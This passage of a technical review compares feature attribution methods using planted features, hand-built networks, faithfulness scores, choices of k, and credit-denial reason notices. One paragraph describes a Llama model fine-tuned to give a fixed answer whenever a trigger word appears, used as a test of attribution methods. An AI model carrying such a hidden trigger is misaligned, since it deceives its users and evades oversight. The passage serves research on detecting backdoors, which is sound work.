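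On the third dataset, L2X selected $x_{11}$ more often than INVASE and BASE-X did, but it had the lowest accuracy in both columns because it more often chose irrelevant features in place of relevant ones. Its k was 5, which left one place for $x_{11}$ after the four features in each input's active group. The accuracy score combines the error of choosing irrelevant features with the error of omitting $x_{11}$, and gives the omission very little weight.

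REAL-X's separately trained predictor can't infer the sign of $x_{11}$ from which features were selected, so showing it $x_{11}$ improves its predictions. In the example, this raises the expected log-likelihood by about 0.13, more than the penalty of 0.05 per feature that REAL-X used on this dataset.

REAL-X's perfect record is partly due to its low penalty for selecting features. The researchers chose each method's penalty by the accuracy of its own predictor, which gave INVASE and BASE-X penalties between 0.125 and 0.2. Irrelevant features made up 10.7 per cent of REAL-X's selection on the first dataset, compared with 1.3 per cent for those two. When Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X only one patch, it too left out the branching feature.

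### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers know what rule a network follows if they set its weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small networks that each implement one known rule, with matching data. It scores each attribution by its mean squared error against the correct one, so the score depends on the size of each feature's attribution as well as the features' order.

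In one network, each numerical feature has a partner that can cancel its effect. In another, the partner determines which of two weights multiplies the feature. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and used the same keys. The table gives the average errors over five trials.

| Method | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained | Choice of weight, hand-built | Choice of weight, trained |
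|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Suppose a feature would add 1 to the output, but its partner cancels that effect. The key assigns +1 to the feature and −1 to the partner. In the hand-built network, the cancellation switches off a hidden unit, so the gradient is zero and the gradient-based methods score both features zero. The Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5, because the feature has an effect only in orderings where it is added before its partner.

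In trained networks, integrated gradients does about as well as Shapley value sampling on this task, so the large gap between the two methods was specific to the hand-built network. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that some gradient remains.

The choice-of-weight network also shows how much the key's values depend on how it is defined. Suppose the two possible weights are 1 and 3, the feature is 2, and the partner selects the weight 3. The output is 6. Lee and colleagues compute the key by setting the feature to zero first and then the partner. Once the feature is zero, the partner has no effect, so the key gives 6 to the feature and 0 to the partner. Shapley values give 4 to the feature and 2 to the partner.

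The partner is much like $x_{11}$, since it determines how another feature affects the output. *Have We Learned to Explain?* treats leaving out such a feature as a fault, but this test counts any credit given to it as an error. Shapley value sampling therefore scores lower here for dividing the credit in a different but reasonable way.

Knowing in advance which features matter is most useful for finding outright mistakes. One hand-built network has features that raise the scores of all classes equally and so can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT gave these features large attributions, with an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. After they corrected it, the error fell to zero. They could not have told from a poor top-k score whether the method, the classifier or the program was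 at fault.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights to give a fixed one-character answer whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Of the methods tested, occlusion gave this trigger word the most weight relative to the other words, and integrated gradients gave it the least. The methods ranked in the same order on a second version of the model, trained harder on the trigger, and the result was clearer, with occlusion's score rising from 0.078 to 1.000. But this version had lost much of its general ability, with an accuracy of only 8 per cent on a maths test, compared with 51 per cent for the first version.

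### Marks that the model has to use

A network doesn't have to use a planted mark just because the mark matches the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier dataset in which dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds, and only attributions to the background counted as correct. They trained a network that was accurate when shown either the animals alone or the backgrounds alone, so an attribution to the animals could also have been correct.

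They solve this by reassigning the labels at random and then altering only the images labelled positive, for example with a watermark or a blur. The original content no longer predicts the label, so a network can be accurate only by using the alteration. The altered region counts as the correct answer for both classes, because the absence of a watermark also indicates the label.

One test used 100 networks trained on altered photographs of similar-looking bird species. Of these, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent, and for them nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP came closest of five methods, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution inside altered regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A map of random noise would have placed 40 per cent there.

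For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifiers reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles. Yet in the first run the articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention weight, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Treviso and Martins had found that attention gave better selections than gradients or erasing words. Both results can hold, because attention in such networks applies to representations that already mix in neighbouring words, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect information about the article before it.

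Selectors trained together with a classifier did much better. When they could select 7 to 15 per cent of the words, nearly all of them picked out the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version of the task, the articles in only one half of the review matched the label. The selectors still chose almost only articles, but one of the two types of selector often included articles from the irrelevant half. Its predictions stayed accurate, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

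### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A planted mark usually stands out, and a method may highlight it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the two explanations with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They placed the same translucent watermark on three versions of the training images:

- In the confounded version, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had the watermark.
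- In the balanced version, half of each class had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts and five splits of the data. The confounded networks clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then explained every test image twice, with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, which passes signals back through the network to the pixels. Their measure is the average absolute attribution of a watermark pixel divided by the average for the whole image:

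$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

$W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $|a_i|$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels.

The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever images the network had trained on. Among the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The ratio was consistently higher for the confounded networks, but the difference was far too small for someone looking at a heatmap to tell the two kinds of network apart. An edge detector that ignores the network also highlighted the watermark.

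Reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But the watermark then lowered the ratio for SHAP and one variant of LRP, and for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. Integrated gradients scales each attribution by the pixel's distance from a baseline, which here was zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual code but close to it in the reversed one. The salience these methods assign therefore partly reflects distance from an arbitrary baseline. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

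A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Brightening the whole image raised the share of attribution on the lightness channel for every method except deconvolution, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

High attribution to an uninformative watermark can be correct, though. A network may use the watermark's pixels to correct for it where it covers an animal. The watermark also affected the networks that had never seen one, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on the balanced ones. The study judges attributions by how the network was trained rather than by how much the watermark changed each output, so some of the attribution may be faithful. It also tests only one network design and only the methods' default settings.

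The same problem affects answer keys that treat all uninformative pixels as irrelevant. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and counts any attribution to the background as an error, since the background doesn't predict the shape. But the network may still need the background to detect the shape's edges. Clark and colleagues also warn that conspicuous targets can make attribution methods look better than they are, and call for planted features that blend in with the image.

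### Redundant features and other kinds of data

When features are redundant, more than one selection can be correct. In the altered beer reviews, one article reveals the label as well as ten do. A method that selects only one gives enough to reproduce the prediction but has low recall, the share of all informative articles that it selects. Zhou and colleagues require at least one article and treat finding the rest as desirable. Requiring the complete list would favour methods that spread credit over duplicates, such as SHAP, over methods that look for a small sufficient set, such as L2X.

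Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute the key from the network itself, so they don't have to guess what it has learned. Their images are cartoon birds made of parts such as beaks and wings, and a part's importance is how much the network's output falls when that part is removed. The method they build on includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on. But this key is occlusion applied to whole parts, so it gives redundant parts no credit.

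They extended the approach to silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace the birds' outlines, and tables with three features. The best method differed for each type of data. On a similarity score where 1 is perfect, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored highest on silhouettes, with only 0.380, RISE on time series, with 0.522, and gradient saliency on tables, with 0.980. On a different measure, LIME came first on silhouettes, with 0.932, while integrated gradients scored close to the random level of 0.5.

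Gradient saliency scores nearly perfectly because the answer key in the tables is the change in output when a feature drops by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The result gives little evidence about which method would find the important words in a review.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a more practical use of answer keys. Before explaining a real model, developers can plant a feature in their own data, train a network that must rely on it, and check whether the chosen method finds it. The data and network design then match the intended use, although a planted word or watermark is still simpler than most of what a model learns on its own.

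## Which score and which k should a comparison use?

Answer keys exist only for data and networks that researchers build themselves. Comparing attribution methods on real film reviews requires choosing a score and a value of k, and this choice can determine which method ranks first.

### Three scores with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an invented classifier of four features. All four are present in the input, and removing a feature sets it to zero. The original example uses whole numbers up to 20. Dividing them by 20 turns them into confidences:

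| Visible features | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 |
| 3, 4 | 0.30 |
| 2, 3 | 0.35 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 |
| one or none | 0 |

Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the example uses infidelity, which tests the size of the attributions as well as their order. It changes the input by a random amount $I$, predicts the resulting drop in confidence from the attribution vector $\phi$, and averages the squared error:

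$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here each random change removes one feature, so infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's attribution and the confidence lost when that feature is removed. Lower infidelity is better. The table compares three attributions, with k = 2 for the other two scores.

| Attribution of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
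|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Q: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| R: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution beats the others on one score, and any two of the scores rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. P is the occlusion attribution, so its infidelity is zero by construction. It comes last on the other two scores because the features interact. Removing feature 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by at most 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.95.

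The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that process documents, sufficiency agreed strongly with AOPC, which averages the confidence lost as more of the top features are removed. A score labelled "infin", apparently infidelity, did not correlate with the other faithfulness scores.

### What an explanation claims

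Shanklin and colleagues break every score down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which classifier response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | selection removed | confidence falls | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only the selection kept | confidence stays high | one comparison |
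| AOPC | top 1, 2, 3… features removed | confidence falls | average |
| Infidelity | random changes | drop matches the attributions | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features removed | larger drops for sets with larger summed attributions | correlation |

They rebuild eight published scores in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They conclude that the scores measure different things, rather than being rough measurements of one quantity. Selecting a set of words can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which of these claims it makes, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

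A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on an irrelevant word such as "Posting" wants to know how the output changes when that word is removed, which comprehensiveness measures. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician starting a hospital shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. Here k depends on how much the clinician has time to read, and the highlights alone should give the same estimated risk as the full notes.

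Ordinary sufficiency gives better scores to highlights that exaggerate the predicted risk. A better score for this purpose is the absolute difference between the model's confidence on the full input and its confidence on the highlights alone, where zero is best.

Choosing a score by purpose guards against cherry-picking only if the developer states both the purpose and the score before running the comparison. Otherwise, the developer can look at the results first and then find a purpose that justifies the most favorable score.

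### The case for a single standard

Other researchers want a common standard or doubt that today's scores are usable. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that a central challenge for the field was to define faithfulness exactly and formally, with concrete ways to evaluate it. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health applications, accepts only validated scores and describes existing faithfulness scores as unsuitable for real use.

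The best numerical evidence for this view comes from Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They took explanations directly from decision trees, whose rules anyone can read, so they knew the explanations were right. On images of simple shapes, these explanations averaged 0.79 on faithfulness correlation, 0.78 on a similar score, and 0.22 on region perturbation, another name for AOPC. They treat 1 as perfect on all three. On a second set of images, whose backgrounds were not black, the averages were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23.

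These figures show that the scores do not measure faithfulness on an absolute scale, but they are weaker evidence that the scores rank methods wrongly. AOPC includes a step before anything is removed, and it is high only if the first few removals destroy the prediction, so 0.22 may be close to the best possible score for those trees. A direct test would check whether the correct explanations score higher than deliberately damaged ones.

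Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a problem that even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not solve. Suppose a model predicts $Y$ from two features, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$, where $X_2$ is noise unrelated to $Y$. The best model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 0.6$, setting $X_2$ to zero lowers the output by 0.6, while setting $X_1$ to zero lowers it by 0.4. A deletion test with k = 1 therefore gives a better score to an attribution that ranks $X_2$ first, even though $X_2$ on its own carries no information about $Y$.

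Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. An attribution to age may describe the model accurately, but it would mislead a doctor looking for risk factors. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define formally what an explanation is for and to test it on data with known answers. They agree with Shanklin and colleagues that use should determine the standard, but they deny that accuracy about the model is enough for most uses. For a top-k comparison, their argument mainly limits what readers may conclude from a good score, and does less to discredit the score itself.

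### Reasons for a credit denial

In US credit law, the use of an explanation does limit k. A lender that denies credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain the right to request them. The official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires no particular number but treats more than four reasons as unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, so four is only advice about readability.

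Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, developed a procedure for such notices at Wells Fargo. Starting from an approved reference profile, it switches one factor after another to the applicant's value and records how each switch changes the log-odds of default, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of default. A factor's contribution, called its Baseline Shapley value, is its average effect over all orders of switching. The notice names the k factors with the largest contributions.

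Shanklin and colleagues prove that this choice also maximises a version of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure already includes an evaluation. They ask whether the law and its purposes support the procedure's choice of reference and its treatment of factors that work together.

Nair and colleagues allow many references, including very favourable profiles, median values and the closest point at which the model would approve the loan. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show the applicant where the application fell short. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One fits this argument because it uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses all applicants, so the rule permits a reference near the threshold but does not require one.

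The main reason given for a denial can depend on which applicants the denied person is compared with, even when all of them only just passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records with six groups of factors and explained 400 denials in each of five runs. They compared each denied applicant with 50 applicants who had just passed. Choosing the 50 whom the model treated most like the denied applicant, instead of drawing them at random, changed the main reason for 32 per cent of denials. Keeping the same comparison applicants but replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 per cent.

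In their most extreme example of one kind of change, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to the log-odds and revolving credit contributed −0.07. The similar group also had late payments but used only 27 per cent of their revolving credit, so the contribution from late payments fell to 0.61 and the contribution from revolving credit rose to 1.14.

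The same example shows why a notice needs a maximum number of reasons rather than a fixed number. Against the random group, only late payments and the length of the credit history had positive contributions. A notice with exactly four reasons would have had to include two factors that counted in the applicant's favour.

How to treat combined effects is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Baseline Shapley values are 2 for each of the two combined factors, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. The table shows what would happen with different notices that each list two reasons.

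| Reasons named | Sum of contributions | Fall if both take the reference values | Fall if all the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments, credit use | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The last two columns show comprehensiveness and sufficiency in log-odds. Baseline Shapley and sufficiency both select late payments and inquiries. Comprehensiveness selects late payments and either credit use or credit history, which tie. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone selects credit history and credit use, because either correction lowers the log-odds by 4. That pair has the lowest comprehensiveness in the table because correcting both factors lowers the log-odds no more than correcting one.

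One purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors, but if the entry for credit use was a mistake, the Baseline Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a problem. It fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice between these methods open. The law supports a short list of factors the model actually used, and its purposes favour a comparison near the approval threshold, but neither determines which near-threshold applicants to use or how to divide a joint effect.

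### Five ways to set k

Most benchmarks have no such user, and researchers set k by one of five rules. Each supports a different claim.

| How k is set | Claim that the result can support |
|---|---|
| A number chosen by the user | With this many words shown, method A preserves more labels than method B. |
| The number of true features | Method A ranks the known features above the others more often. |
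| The smallest k within five points of full accuracy | Method A needs fewer features to reach this accuracy. |
| A percentage of the input | With the same share of each input shown, method A does better. |
| A curve over all k | Method A does better at certain sizes, or on average over all sizes. |

A fixed number suits a display with limited space, but it hides differences in input length, which is why ERASER uses percentages.

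A researcher can set k to the number of true features only when those features are known. This choice does not test whether a method can identify how many features matter, because the researcher supplies that number. The method also selects one wrong feature for every true feature it misses, so the share of true features found always equals the share of selected features that are true.

The five-point rule, from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, rewards encoding when each method's own predictor measures the accuracy, as with L2X's single pixel. Even with a separate evaluator, the rule can hide large differences in accuracy at smaller k. Suppose the full input gives 90 per cent accuracy, so the cutoff is 85. Method A reaches 84.9 per cent with 8 words but needs 30 to reach 85. Method B reaches only 80 per cent with 8 words but gets to 85 with 10. The rule reports k = 30 for A and k = 10 for B,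 although A is much better for a reader who wants only 8 words.

Percentages adapt to length, but they are coarse for short texts. Jethani and colleagues round the number of features up, so the top 1 and 5 per cent of a 16-token text are the same single token, and an average over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent counts that token's result twice. This average also gives three-fifths of its weight to selections of at most a tenth of the input, while an even average over all sizes would give them about a tenth.

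A full curve shows the most, but much of the information disappears when researchers reduce it to one number. The four-feature example makes this visible for comprehensiveness:

| k | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over k = 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The order is P, Q, R at k = 1 and the reverse at k = 2. The average gives a third order, P, R, Q, which doesn't hold at any single k. For a review with 400 positions, 390 of the 401 values of k are above ten, so the average mostly reflects selections that nobody would read as an explanation. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the curve and stating in advance which range of k matters for the intended use.

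### What a results table has to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, covering the choices that define an attribution and the evidence that supports it. The table applies the checklist to the February 2018 comparison in which Chen and colleagues tested L2X, Taylor, saliency, SHAP and LIME with ten words per film review.

| Checklist item | The film-review comparison |
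|---|---|
| Model and output explained | small convolutional network with 90 per cent accuracy; its probabilities for "positive" and "negative" |
| Definition of a feature | one of 400 word positions |
| Reference input | padding in the test |
| Meaning of a missing feature | L2X zeroes the word's embedding in training; the test inserts padding |
| Sampling design | default number of samples for SHAP and LIME |
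| Mathematical guarantees | relevant to SHAP, but L2X does not divide the output among words |
| Random variation | one score per method, no error bars |
| Sanity checks with random weights or labels | the standard checks appeared only later in 2018 |
| Faithfulness and stability | post-hoc accuracy and variational mutual information; no stability score |
| Known failure modes | ten words among 390 padding tokens look unlike the training reviews |

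The item on random variation is easy to satisfy. For instance, *CID* (2025), which compares four explanation methods on tables of medical data, reports its sufficiency scores with error bars of two standard errors.

The checklist covers attributions in general, and it leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge a top-k score. None of its items asks for k or a random baseline. One of Sarpong and Commey's own model answers reports an insertion score of 0.74 for integrated gradients on photographs. Without the score of a random pixel order on the same photographs, a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. A top-k table therefore needs a few more entries:

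- the value of k, the reason for it, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results
- the fill-in value used in the test, which may differ from the attribution method's own reference
- the scores of random selections and, where someone can compute it, the best possible score
- the number of test inputs and the uncertainty of the difference between methods
- any method trained or tuned for this score or this k

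For the film reviews, Chen and colleagues chose k = 10 themselves, had no random baseline, and trained L2X on a target close to the score. Their results therefore support only the narrow claim that L2X's ten words preserved this classifier's labels slightly more often than Taylor's when padding replaced the rest. They can't show whether Taylor would have beaten L2X at another k.
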